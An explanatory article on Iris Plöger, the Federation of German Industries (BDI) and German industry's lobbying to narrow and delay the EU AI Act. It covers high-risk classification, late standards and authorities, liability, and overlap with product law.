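# Iris Plöger, the BDI and German industry's call to delay the EU AI Act

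## Who is Iris Plöger, and what does the AI Act require of industrial companies?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the following three years. German industry accepted such a law in principle, then asked for fewer rules and more time to comply.

Iris Plöger was the member of management responsible for digital policy at the Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025 the BDI (2025) urged lawmakers in Berlin to keep the German law implementing the AI Act lean and to pass it quickly, because companies needed legal certainty. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a paper on the later amendment to the Act, the federation complained that the proposed adjustments did not yet amount to real simplification.

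Plöger is a lawyer who practised competition and IT law at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer from 2000 and joined the BDI's law department in 2004, according to *Iris Plöger*, the federation's profile page. She became head of the department for digitalisation and industrial value chains in 2015, and from 2016 she ran the department for digitalisation, innovation and healthcare. The BDI announced that its vice-presidents had agreed to nominate her for the executive board from 1 April 2017. By 2025 she was responsible for digitalisation, innovation, healthcare, law, competition and consumer policy, according to *Iris Plöger*, a short profile for the Falling Walls science conference. The AI Act affects several of these areas because it regulates software, works largely through product law and covers medical devices, among other things.

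Her English title is a little misleading because the BDI also uses "Executive Board" for its Vorstand, which brings together the president, the vice-presidents and the chairs of the member associations. The Vorstand adopts the guidelines for the federation's work, according to the BDI's *Board of Directors*. Plöger sat on the Hauptgeschäftsführung, the management under the director general, Tanja Gönner. She therefore represented a federation whose general policy others set, and her own words and the BDI's papers are separate evidence.

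She no longer holds the seat. The BDI's entry in the public register of lobbyists at the German parliament and government still listed her among the people who lobby for it on 19 December 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The BDI's March organisation chart (2026) shows only Gönner, Holger Lösch and Wolfgang Niedermark at the top, and the register entry dated 20 August does not list Plöger either (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). She probably left around the turn of the year, but neither the chart nor the register gives a date or a reason.

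The BDI has also reorganised her field. An older BDI chart shows a separate department for digitalisation and innovation under Thomas Koenen. Koenen now shares a department for innovation, security and technology with Matthias Wachter. It seems to come under Lösch, whose office is labelled "technology and economic environment" on the BDI's *Holger Lösch* page.

### The BDI and its neighbours

The BDI is a federation of sector associations, which companies join. In its 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister, it lists 38 sector associations, with more than 100,000 companies and about eight million employees in Germany. It reports spending about €9.55 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about €7.81 million in 2024, though the staff time fell from the equivalent of roughly 43 full-time posts to 39. It also says it measures its success by how far its positions become political reality.

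Few of those 100,000 companies develop large AI models, while far more buy AI, build it into a product or run it in their own plants. This partly explains why product law is so prominent in the BDI's complaints.

Other German associations argued about the AI Act from different positions. Bitkom represents digital companies, including software houses, telecoms operators and the German subsidiaries of American technology groups. ZVEI represents the electrical and digital industry, whose members make products such as sensors, drives and control systems. The KI Bundesverband represents AI companies, many of them start-ups. The DIHK is the umbrella body of the chambers of industry and commerce. BDI membership is voluntary, but German law requires most commercial businesses, including restaurants, to belong to a chamber. The DIHK therefore describes its task as advocating the general interests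 of the commercial economy.

The BDI, Bitkom and ZVEI share senior figures, so it is easy to credit a statement to the wrong body. Ralf Wintergerst is a vice-president of the BDI, but Bitkom (2026) published his comments on the German cabinet's August meeting on competitiveness and key technologies. Gunther Kegel, another BDI vice-president, is listed as president of ZVEI in a conference programme from DIN, the German standards institute. Calls for a delay from Bitkom or ZVEI therefore came from close to the BDI's leadership, but they were not BDI statements.

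### Two routes to "high risk"

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, except for medical or safety purposes, software that infers employees' emotions at work. Makers of high-risk systems must meet a long list of duties before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties, so that people can find out that they are talking to a machine or looking at artificial material. Most other AI, including much of what runs in factories, faces hardly any specific duties under the Act.

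The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Large language models are the main example. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Industrial companies are usually customers of these providers, so they benefit from these duties more often than they have to fulfil them.

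The high-risk class matters most to manufacturers, and a system can enter it in two ways.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk under the AI Act is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes biometrics, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. A manufacturer is most likely to be affected through its personnel department, because the list also covers software that screens job applicants or monitors workers' performance. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

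The other is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws covering machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices, radio equipment and more. This route applies only if the AI is such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law already requires a check by an outside body before sale. Cars, aircraft and trains are in a separate part of the annex, and the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU has to write the requirements into the rules for those vehicles.

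A hypothetical company builds robot cells in which a robot arm stacks crates while a camera system monitors the floor around it. When the software detects a person within reach, it stops the arm. The company trained the software on images of people in factory halls, and the software keeps adjusting itself at the customer's plant.

Under the Act's 2024 text, which the BDI was arguing about, this detector was high-risk. It performs a safety function, since its failure could injure someone, so it meets the first condition. The second condition depends on the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and requires an outside check for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. If the software had stopped learning before delivery, lawyers could argue about whether it was still "self-evolving", and all the high-risk duties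 would depend on the answer. A second camera on the same line that picks out scratched crates would not be high-risk, because its failure would only result in a customer receiving a scratched crate.

### What the maker has to do

The company that sells the robot cell under its own name counts as the provider of the detector, even if it bought the software from a supplier. It must therefore meet the provider's duties itself, and it needs a contract that requires the supplier to give it the necessary information.

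The company must run a risk management process over the whole life of the system. Its engineers list what could go wrong, including misuse they can reasonably foresee. For example, someone may crouch behind a crate, dust may settle on the lens, or a worker may wave a glove in front of the camera to stop the arm and take a break. The engineers then reduce these risks and test the result against metrics set in advance.

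The Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If nearly all the images show men standing in bright halls, the detector may work poorly for a woman kneeling in a dim one. The company must look for such gaps and deal with them.

Before the sale, the company must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies. The documentation must cover the system's design, data, testing and known limits, and the company must keep it for ten years. The system must record events automatically so that, after an accident, an investigator can reconstruct what the detector registered and when. The company also needs instructions for the customer and a quality management system.

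The Act requires human oversight even for a device that has to react in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each stop. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, and intervene or shut it down. They should also be aware of the temptation to trust it too much. The company has to design the system to allow this oversight, and the customer has to assign competent staff. Separate requirements cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

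A conformity assessment checks all of this before the product goes on sale. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment alone, through a procedure called internal control. For the robot cell, the assessment must involve a "notified body", an outside testing organisation that a member state has approved. The notified body examines the AI requirements as part of the assessment that machinery law already prescribes, so the Act adds no separate procedure at this stage. If the result is positive, the company signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU requirements.

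A detector that keeps learning will, by next year, differ somewhat from the system the notified body assessed. The Act lets the company describe the expected changes in advance and requires a new assessment only for substantial changes outside that description. After the sale, the company must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

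The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how many missed detections per million that allows, or how to count them. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, with experts from national bodies such as DIN. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

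Following a standard is voluntary. A company without one can still comply, but it has to choose its own methods, justify them and hope that the notified body accepts them, which is expensive and harder for a firm of 80 people than for Siemens. In some cases a standard also changes the procedure. A provider of certain biometric systems may assess them itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full, but must otherwise go to a notified body. The self-adjusting robot detector needs an outside check either way, though a standard would give the company and the notified body the same criteria. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

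### The original timetable

The 2024 text spread the start of these duties over four dates. An amendment later moved the two for high-risk systems.

| Original date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on companies to see that staff who work with AI know enough about it |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duties for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, and most of the remaining provisions |
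| 2 August 2027 | The duties for Annex I systems, such as the robot cell's detector |

Providers of GPAI models that were on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act, and the Commission could not fine any GPAI provider before August 2026. The Act covered high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their makers significantly changed the design afterwards, but the rules were stricter for systems that public authorities use.

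The robot builder formally had three years from the Act's entry into force, but it had to start work well before the final summer. The data duties apply to how a company trains its software, and a notified body needs finished documentation before it can examine anything. If a standard had appeared shortly before August 2027, the engineers would already have made most of the decisions it was meant to guide.

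## What did Plöger and the BDI want from the law?

No statement by Plöger on the AI Act itself has come to light, whether from its adoption in spring 2024, its entry into force that August or the dispute over delay in 2025. She may well have discussed it on panels or with journalists, though.

Plöger's one known statement on AI is older and concerns research and funding. Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair, published it without a date. In it, Plöger warned that Germany risked losing ground to the United States and China because, although the country was strong in basic research, "far too little account is still taken" of the findings. She said politicians needed to improve the transfer of technology to industry and support AI start-ups. She apparently also wanted more money for research and development, ideally together with other EU states and the Commission, and counted "the Franco-German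 engine" among Europe's strengths.

The statement probably dates from 2018 or soon after. The trade fair's article puts private investment in AI in Europe at €2.4 billion, which fits estimates from that time, and refers to a Roland Berger study of AI start-ups, apparently the one the consultancy published in 2018. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, so the statement cannot show what she thought of it.

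The BDI's papers on the Act name people other than Plöger. Polina Khubbeeva, from the department for digitalisation and innovation, edited a long position paper in September 2023. In December 2024, Khubbeeva worked on a paper about liability with Nadine Rossmann from the law department. Plöger's portfolio included both fields in 2025, so she presumably knew and backed these positions, but neither paper quotes her. In a press release on the later talks about relief for industrial AI, the BDI quoted its deputy director general, Holger Lösch. Plöger had probably left by then.

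### A smaller high-risk class

The BDI accepted the basic design of the Act from the start. In the 2021 article *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, it welcomed the Commission's plan to sort AI by risk but complained that the high-risk class was too broad. It argued that the class would include less risky industrial software, which would discourage small companies and start-ups. The BDI gave no example of a harmless system that the draft would have classed as high-risk. It mentioned fault detection in production and chatbots for standard questions only to show companies that AI can be simple.

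Jörg Asmussen, the head of the German Insurance Association (GDV), asked the EU on behalf of twelve leading trade associations to exclude linear models, statistical methods and any algorithm without machine learning from its definition of AI. Otherwise, he said, the EU risked regulating software in general. The GDV's *We need to recognize the potential of artificial intelligence* does not list the twelve, so it is unclear whether the BDI was among them.

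In July 2023 the BDI went further. Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission had just begun their final negotiations on the text, and the BDI and the employers' association BDA sent them nine demands, titled *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023). The two associations wanted the law to cover only systems that keep learning by themselves. The law would then have covered the robot builder's self-adjusting detector, but not if the company had frozen the software before delivery, even though a frozen detector can overlook a kneeling worker just as easily. Taken literally, the definition would also have excluded most chatbots, since their underlying models usually stay the same while people use them.

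The BDI's own paper two months later, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), was milder. In it, the BDI asked for a definition of AI based on "learning capability" and some autonomy, in line with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

The September paper contained a more careful proposal for AI in products. A product may need an outside check for reasons unrelated to its AI, and the BDI wanted the AI to count as high-risk only if it directly influenced the safety-relevant parts that made the check necessary. For example, a press might need a check because its closing mechanism is dangerous, but AI that only predicts when the press needs an oil change would not count as high-risk. The robot cell's detector would rightly have remained high-risk. The BDI also wanted industries that the EU already regulates tightly, such as medical devices and aviation,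 to be handled separately under their own laws. This was an early form of the complaint about double regulation.

The BDI took a similar position on Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. It wanted the context and type of use to determine whether a listed system was high-risk, and it wanted systems with a purely accessory role to be exempt. In July the BDI and BDA had praised Parliament's draft for letting companies contest a classification. By September the BDI was worried about the procedure, because a company that considered its listed system harmless would have to notify the authorities and wait for them to confirm it.

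The most far-reaching demand in the July paper was that providers certify high-risk systems themselves, with outside checks only for particularly risky uses in certain sectors. The BDI and BDA argued that mandatory outside checks cost money, delay innovation and hardly reduce risk any further, and that the testing bodies might build up expertise too slowly and create a backlog. The claim about risk is the weak point because they offered no evidence for it, and a maker under pressure to deliver has an obvious interest in passing its own product. The worry about a backlog does not depend on that claim and is more convincing.

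### Who should answer for a large model?

Parliament also wanted duties for the makers of "foundation models", which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The BDI objected that these makers cannot know all the later uses of a model and so cannot assess their risks. It wanted the responsibility to fall on whoever decides what a system is for. It also rejected an early assessment of a model's effects on democracy, arguing that it was up to governments to define such risks.

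This was a slightly odd position for a federation whose members mostly buy these models. A machine builder that puts a language model into a control panel knows the purpose but cannot examine the model, and if the model's maker has no obligations to the builder, the builder carries the legal risk. The BDI saw this problem and asked for "limited information obligations" so that the necessary knowledge did not stay with one company. It was less accommodating about copyright. In July the BDI and BDA asked for a discussion of whether companies could feasibly disclose their use of protected training material, and in September the BDI wanted the required summary of that material deleted.

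### The request for 36 months

The draft under discussion in July 2023 gave companies 24 months before the duties applied. The BDI and BDA asked for 36, and suggested that high-risk AI under the product laws listed in the drafts' Annex II (Annex I in the final text) might get 48. They said companies needed a realistic period to put the standards into practice, and that the authorities, notified bodies and companies all had to build up expertise.

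By September the BDI was calling 36 months "the absolute minimum time frame" for companies and market surveillance authorities, and it backed the Council's version of the article. It no longer mentioned 48 months, but this need not mean that it had changed its mind, because it explained that it was only comparing options that one of the institutions had already proposed.

German industry was therefore asking for more time well before anyone could blame late standards. This may have been foresight, since the BDI named standards and testing bodies as the likely bottlenecks two years before the dispute over delay. But it might have asked for another year regardless. The July paper does not show which is true, because it covers the reasons in a single sentence and does not estimate how long any of the steps would take.

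The final text gave the BDI part of what it wanted.

| What the BDI asked for in 2023 | What the Act of 2024 provided |
|---|---|
| The actual use decides whether a listed system is high-risk | An exemption for listed systems without significant risk, unless they profile people |
| Providers certify high-risk systems themselves (with the BDA) | Yes for most Annex III uses, no for products that already needed an outside check |
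| No duty on users to assess the effects on fundamental rights | A duty for public bodies and some private users, for instance in credit scoring |
| Labels for deepfakes only, none for text | Labels for deepfakes, and for some AI-written texts on matters of public interest |
| No published summary of training material | A published summary |
| 36 months for everyone, perhaps 48 for AI in products (with the BDA) | 24 months for Annex III systems, 36 for AI in products |

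Manufacturers came out of this better than the later complaints suggest, at least for the AI in their products.

### From the text of the law to its enforcement

The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to set the rules on penalties and name the authorities that enforce the Act. After the vote, German business turned to these questions.

In June 2024 the Bankenverband, the association of private banks, published a joint paper titled *Die Forderungen der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*. The title attributes the demands to "German business", but the text lists no signatories and does not confirm that the BDI took part. The associations behind it wanted the Act interpreted the same way across the EU, with no extra German rules. They warned against repeating the experience with data protection, where 17 federal and state authorities share supervision.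 They also asked the Commission for prompt guidelines, with checklists and step-by-step instructions, on questions such as when a system is high-risk. They did not ask for a postponement, and they praised the Act for giving consumers and companies certainty.

Some of these demands match the BDI's earlier ones, including the wish to keep conventional software out of the definition of AI. On copyright, however, the associations called the duty to document the use of protected works decisive and wanted it in the Code of Practice as well, whereas nine months earlier the BDI had tried to get the summary of training material struck out. The joint paper is therefore poor evidence of what the BDI itself thought. The associations may have needed the wording to keep the support of media companies.

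The BDI's own eight-page paper on enforcement also covered the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected products. The BDI sent it to the Chancellery, members of the Bundestag and the ministries for justice, digital affairs and the economy on 29 July 2024, according to the register entry for the BDI's *Nationale Durchführung von AI-Act und Data Act* (2024). The paper was probably written in June, the date given in a footnote in Dose (2026), a BDI statement on the Data Act. It mainly called for a "harmonised, lean and user-oriented" enforcement structure, and the BDI used almost the same words about the German implementing bill in October 2025.

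In July 2023 the BDI and BDA had already complained that competing activities in different ministries were delaying a decision on who should be responsible for AI, and had urged the government to start planning supervision early. Enforcement was one of the nine points they made then, and a year later the BDI devoted a separate paper to it. The register's summary of that paper does not mention the deadlines.

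### Against a separate liability law

The BDI also wanted to postpone the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022, until the negotiations on the AI Act were over. When the EU institutions took up the directive again in late 2024, the BDI asked them to drop it.

The directive was meant to make it easier to sue over damage caused by AI. Suppose the robot arm injures a worker, who blames the company that built the cell. Under Article 3, the worker could ask a court, even before suing, to order the company to hand over relevant evidence about its high-risk system. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached a duty of care. Article 4 then allowed the court, under certain conditions, to presume that the breach had led to the detector's failure. The company could try to prove the opposite.

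The BDI's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, dated 4 December 2024, said there was no legal gap to fill. The AI Act would oblige companies to document their systems, the EU had just extended product liability to software, and national law on damages also applied. The BDI wanted the EU to try out these laws first and add to them only if a new evaluation showed a need. It also feared "fishing expeditions", in which people demand internal documents in the hope of finding grounds for a claim. Because Article 4 also covered AI outside the high-risk class, the BDI worried that cautious developers might follow the high-risk rules for harmless systems. Its *AI Liability Directive*, a short English summary, warned that companies could drift into "over-compliance with the AI Act".

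If the talks went on anyway, the BDI wanted to limit the presumption in Article 4 to high-risk systems. It also wanted to delete the presumption that applied to companies that refuse to hand over evidence, because it thought an ordinary court sanction such as a fine was enough. It wanted claimants to have to show that their claim was probable, not just plausible, and it wanted companies never to have to disclose their algorithms or complete training data.

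The claim that there was no gap is fairly convincing for the injured worker, because the new product liability rules cover physical injury and contain their own provisions on evidence. It is much weaker for a job applicant whom recruitment software wrongly rejected. Those rules do not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the applicant has to rely on national law. The AI Act helps only indirectly, because a provider keeps its technical documentation for the authorities and does not have to show it to the applicant. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because no agreement was in sight.

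In December 2024 the BDI still took the Act's original dates for high-risk systems as given. It argued that claimants did not need a liability law, partly because of the duties the Act imposed. By 15 July 2025 the BDI (2025) found the saying "the US innovates, the EU regulates" increasingly true, and put the AI Act first in its list of the EU's digital laws. German industry's calls for postponement that year are hard to reconcile with the earlier argument. Without the liability directive, a delay also meant that a rejected applicant would wait longer for the duties that were supposed to make the directive unnecessary.

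## Why did German industry say it could not comply in time?

During 2025 German business associations stopped accepting the Act's deadlines. Their main argument was that it was unfair to hold companies to these deadlines while the EU and the German government were missing their own. The DIHK's *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a statement on the planned German implementing law, makes this argument briefly. ZVEI's *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, a paper of 19 June 2025, makes it at greater length and adds that the Act duplicates older product law.

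| What companies were waiting for | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then 31 August 2025 | The first took effect in October 2026, with the rest still in development |
| The Code of Practice for GPAI models | 2 May 2025 | It appeared on 10 July 2025 |
| German supervisory authorities | 2 August 2025 | The law naming them took effect on 29 July 2026 |
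| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | 2 February 2026 | A draft appeared on 19 May 2026 |

Associations have an interest in making their members' problems sound serious, so it helps to hear from individual companies. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025, most of them video calls of 38 to 55 minutes, and a later workshop with 15 participants. The group was deliberately varied and included SAP, BMW, the bank N26, small makers of medical software and several civil society organisations. Two researchers sorted the transcripts by recurring themes. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, commissioned the study, and the KI Bundesverband supported it and gave access to its networks, which may have made dissatisfied AI companies easier to find. A sample like this can show how a problem affects a company,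 but not how common the problem is.

### Late standards

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. In September 2024 the two bodies reported "significant delays". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the old request with a new one for ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The new deadline was only ten weeks away, so probably no one expected the standards by then. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

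In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC resorted to unusual measures to try to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the usual final vote.

CEN-CENELEC will miss that date for several of the standards. Its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026 and is forecast for publication in January 2027. Its logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is forecast for May 2027. Its risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also reached public enquiry only in May 2026. In June 2025 ZVEI had expected the standards to be about two years late, and this estimate has been fairly accurate.

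The one finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the duties for recruitment software and other Annex III systems were originally due to start. The robot builder can use EN 18286 to organise its responsibilities and paperwork, but it still has no standard for its detector's accuracy.

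The factual part of the complaint is therefore correct. EU lawmakers conceded in a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment of July 2026, that the late arrival of standards and national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected".

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so their absence does not by itself prevent compliance, but a company without one has to justify its own methods. ZVEI also pointed to the cost of outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess certain products itself only if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it has to go to a notified body, and if the standards are missing, many manufacturers may need one at the same time. ZVEI cited a Commission study that found that assessing an AI product can cost more than €300,000, though this is presumably the upper end.

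Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil society group that litigates for civil rights, was more critical of industry. He told Hacker and colleagues that many of the delays were closely linked to companies themselves, and he found it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" for companies to cause delays and then use them to reopen the debate. Industry supplies experts to the committee that writes the standards, but so do universities and NGOs, and Bering gave no example of a company that had held up a draft. The difficulty of the work may be enough to explain the delay. Whoever is to blame, the robot builder with 80 employees has no standard to follow.

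### Late guidance on high risk

According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems are high-risk. The draft guidelines came less than eleven weeks before the Annex III duties were originally due to start. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

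Industry's complaint in 2025 was in effect that lawmakers had set this deadline too late, since even guidelines published on time would have left companies only six months to comply. The Commission had not yet missed the deadline. SAP and N26 both told Hacker and colleagues that they were waiting for help with classification, and an unnamed engineering company said that the promised examples "still haven't materialized".

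In early 2025 the Commission issued guidance on what counts as an AI system, but ZVEI found it too vague for industry. ZVEI objected that the term "inference" could also cover mathematical optimisation, which the Commission had meant to exclude.

The part on products in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives fairly concrete examples of safety components. One is software that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop, which a robot builder could have guessed. The draft is more useful for software with no obvious connection to safety. For example, AI that makes a gas heater burn more efficiently counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when a household likes its rooms warm does not count, because a mistake means a cold room or a higher bill.

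For some machines and toys, the law requires an outside check unless the maker applies harmonised standards. The Commission's draft guidelines treat AI safety components in these products as high-risk even if the maker applies those standards. A company that had assumed in 2025 that applying them would avoid high-risk status would have had to revise its plans in May 2026. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so even the final version will not settle such disputes.

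Late guidance mattered most for products near the boundary of the high-risk category. Empion, which makes recruitment software, had little reason to wait for it because Annex III covers recruitment. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, told Hacker and colleagues that the company had started risk analyses and testing early and that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible".

### Double regulation

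ZVEI's most important complaint was about Article 6(1) and Section A of Annex I, under which AI in machinery, radio equipment and medical devices becomes high-risk. ZVEI argued that the older product laws already ensured safety and health, whether or not a product used AI, and that the Act added work and contradictions without adding much protection.

Software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays is itself a medical device, so it can be high-risk under the AI Act without being a safety component. Most software of this kind is high-risk because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to check it.

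The company already has a risk management system, and there is a harmonised standard for it, EN ISO 14971. The AI Act also requires a risk management system, so the company has to compare the Act with medical device law and find out what is missing. ZVEI reported that a draft Commission Q&A on how the two laws interact contained about 40 questions and still did not cover everything. ZVEI saw unresolved conflicts over risk management, clinical studies and the point at which a change to the product requires a new assessment. The companies in the interview study saw another conflict, because medical device law requires clinical evidence before the CE mark, whereas the AI Act seemed to them to imply the reverse order.

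The Act addresses this duplication by letting a maker build the AI checks into the risk and quality systems it already has (Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3)). The Commission describes this as a "single compliance framework". The fracture software company could keep one risk file and add, for instance, a test of whether the software misses more fractures in patient groups that are rare in the training data.

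Doreen Soeder, the head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, wanted nearly the same thing. She told Hacker and colleagues that, ideally, the notified body would extend its checklist, but it may not be able to do so in practice. Julia Hoxha, the head of another health technology company, Zana Technologies, said that notified bodies were already overworked and feared that one might approve the medical device now and assess the AI only later. Much of the complaint about double regulation is therefore about a shortage of testers, which a single file would not fix.

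The large overlap also weakens part of ZVEI's case. Soeder called human oversight the only "really new" element and said the Act mostly spelled out what medical device law had already implied about data quality and bias. If she is right, the additional work should be moderate once the company knows what that work is. ZVEI's claim that the older laws were sufficient leaves out fundamental rights, which the Act is meant to protect along with health and safety.

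ZVEI had a stronger argument about definitions. Machinery law and the AI Act define "safety component" differently, so a part can be a safety component under machinery law but not under the AI Act. The Commission's draft says that only the AI Act's definition counts for the high-risk class. This tells manufacturers which definition to use for that class, but they still have to work with both.

Double regulation is a better reason to change the law than to postpone it because, unlike the problem of late standards, it does not go away with time. A later deadline would have given the fracture software company longer to sort out the overlap but would not have removed it.

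### Germany's late authorities

Every member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority and one authority responsible for notified bodies by 2 August 2025 (Bundesrat, 2026). Germany's digital ministry did not have its draft law implementing the AI Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, ready for consultation until September 2025 (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2025).

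The BDI (2025) replied on 10 October in a paper with the same title. It called for speed and accepted the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms and other networks, as the central authority for now. In the medium term it wanted a new digital regulator under the digital ministry. It welcomed the decision to have the authorities already responsible for products such as machinery also supervise the AI in them. For uses that affect fundamental rights, it preferred a new chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur to the data protection authorities, because it considered those authorities inexperienced in product law and unfriendly to innovation.

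The BDI objected to the authorities' power to classify a system as high-risk against its maker's view, because it thought this would complicate an already difficult distinction. The objection is weak because, without that power, the robot builder could declare its detector harmless and nobody could correct the classification before an accident.

The government's bill followed in early 2026, and the BDI again asked for speed in its response of 13 March, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It had dropped its firm demand for a new regulator and now paid more attention to the testing bodies. It called their timely appointment critical, and wanted the state to recognise existing approvals from related product laws and add the AI requirements to them. It welcomed a plan for the Bundesnetzagentur to advise companies on individual cases. In October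 it had said that the authorities should not only impose sanctions, but it now went further and said that sanctions should come second.

On 11 June, the day of the Bundestag vote, Bitkom's press release *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) called Germany's law implementing the AI Act long awaited. The law took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU deadline, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) took on its new role the same day.

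Industry wanted the German law sooner and the EU duties later, and the two demands are mostly consistent. The German law mainly settles whom a company can ask, who supervises it and who approves the notified bodies, and a company needs to know these things before it can comply. Also, in its October paper, the BDI asked for simpler rules for products under Annex I, not a postponement.

However, the lack of authorities becomes a weaker reason for delay once they exist, and Germany could hardly use it for much longer after July 2026. Some companies also benefited from the lack of authorities. Zerhusen complained to Hacker and colleagues that firms trying to comply were at a disadvantage because others ignored the law while nobody enforced it. Bering expected understaffed authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and warned that a formal pause would also protect companies that broke the rules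 deliberately and seriously.

The interviews confirm that companies faced all four problems, but they do not show that companies were unable to comply. Several had begun to prepare, and N26 said that many of the required elements were already in place because banks are so heavily regulated. But in a ZVEI survey of its members, 65 per cent did not yet know how they would implement the Act. ZVEI did not say how many had answered. It listed unclear economic benefits, data problems and a lack of skilled staff, rather than regulation, as the biggest obstacles to using AI.

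### The Code of Practice

The dispute over the Code of Practice concerned providers of GPAI models, which can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they meet their duties. A manufacturer that only buys such a model does not sign it.

Under the third draft, published in March 2025, every signatory would document its model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models would make 16 further commitments. They would set up a safety framework, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and, in some cases, bring in outside assessors.

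The BDI criticised the draft code on 31 March in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It complained of "highly demanding and costly reporting and compliance burdens", especially for the industrial use of AI, and said the draft gave too little guidance on how to comply with the Act.

Most of these burdens would have fallen on the model providers. A machine builder that buys a language model and builds it into a control panel does not have to write a safety framework or report incidents under the Code, though it might pay more for the model if the provider passes on its costs.

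Fine-tuning worried industry more. If the machine builder trains the model further on its own service manuals, it may become a provider. ZVEI warned that the builder would then have duties that were hard to fulfil without inside knowledge of the original model. The think tank Centre for European Policy (cep) shared this worry, and Küsters called for clear thresholds in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*.

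The Commission set a threshold in separate guidelines in July 2025. A company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model on service manuals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most industrial companies would not become providers. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that a question remained for the few that would, because only the original provider can know, for example, how it dealt with copyright.

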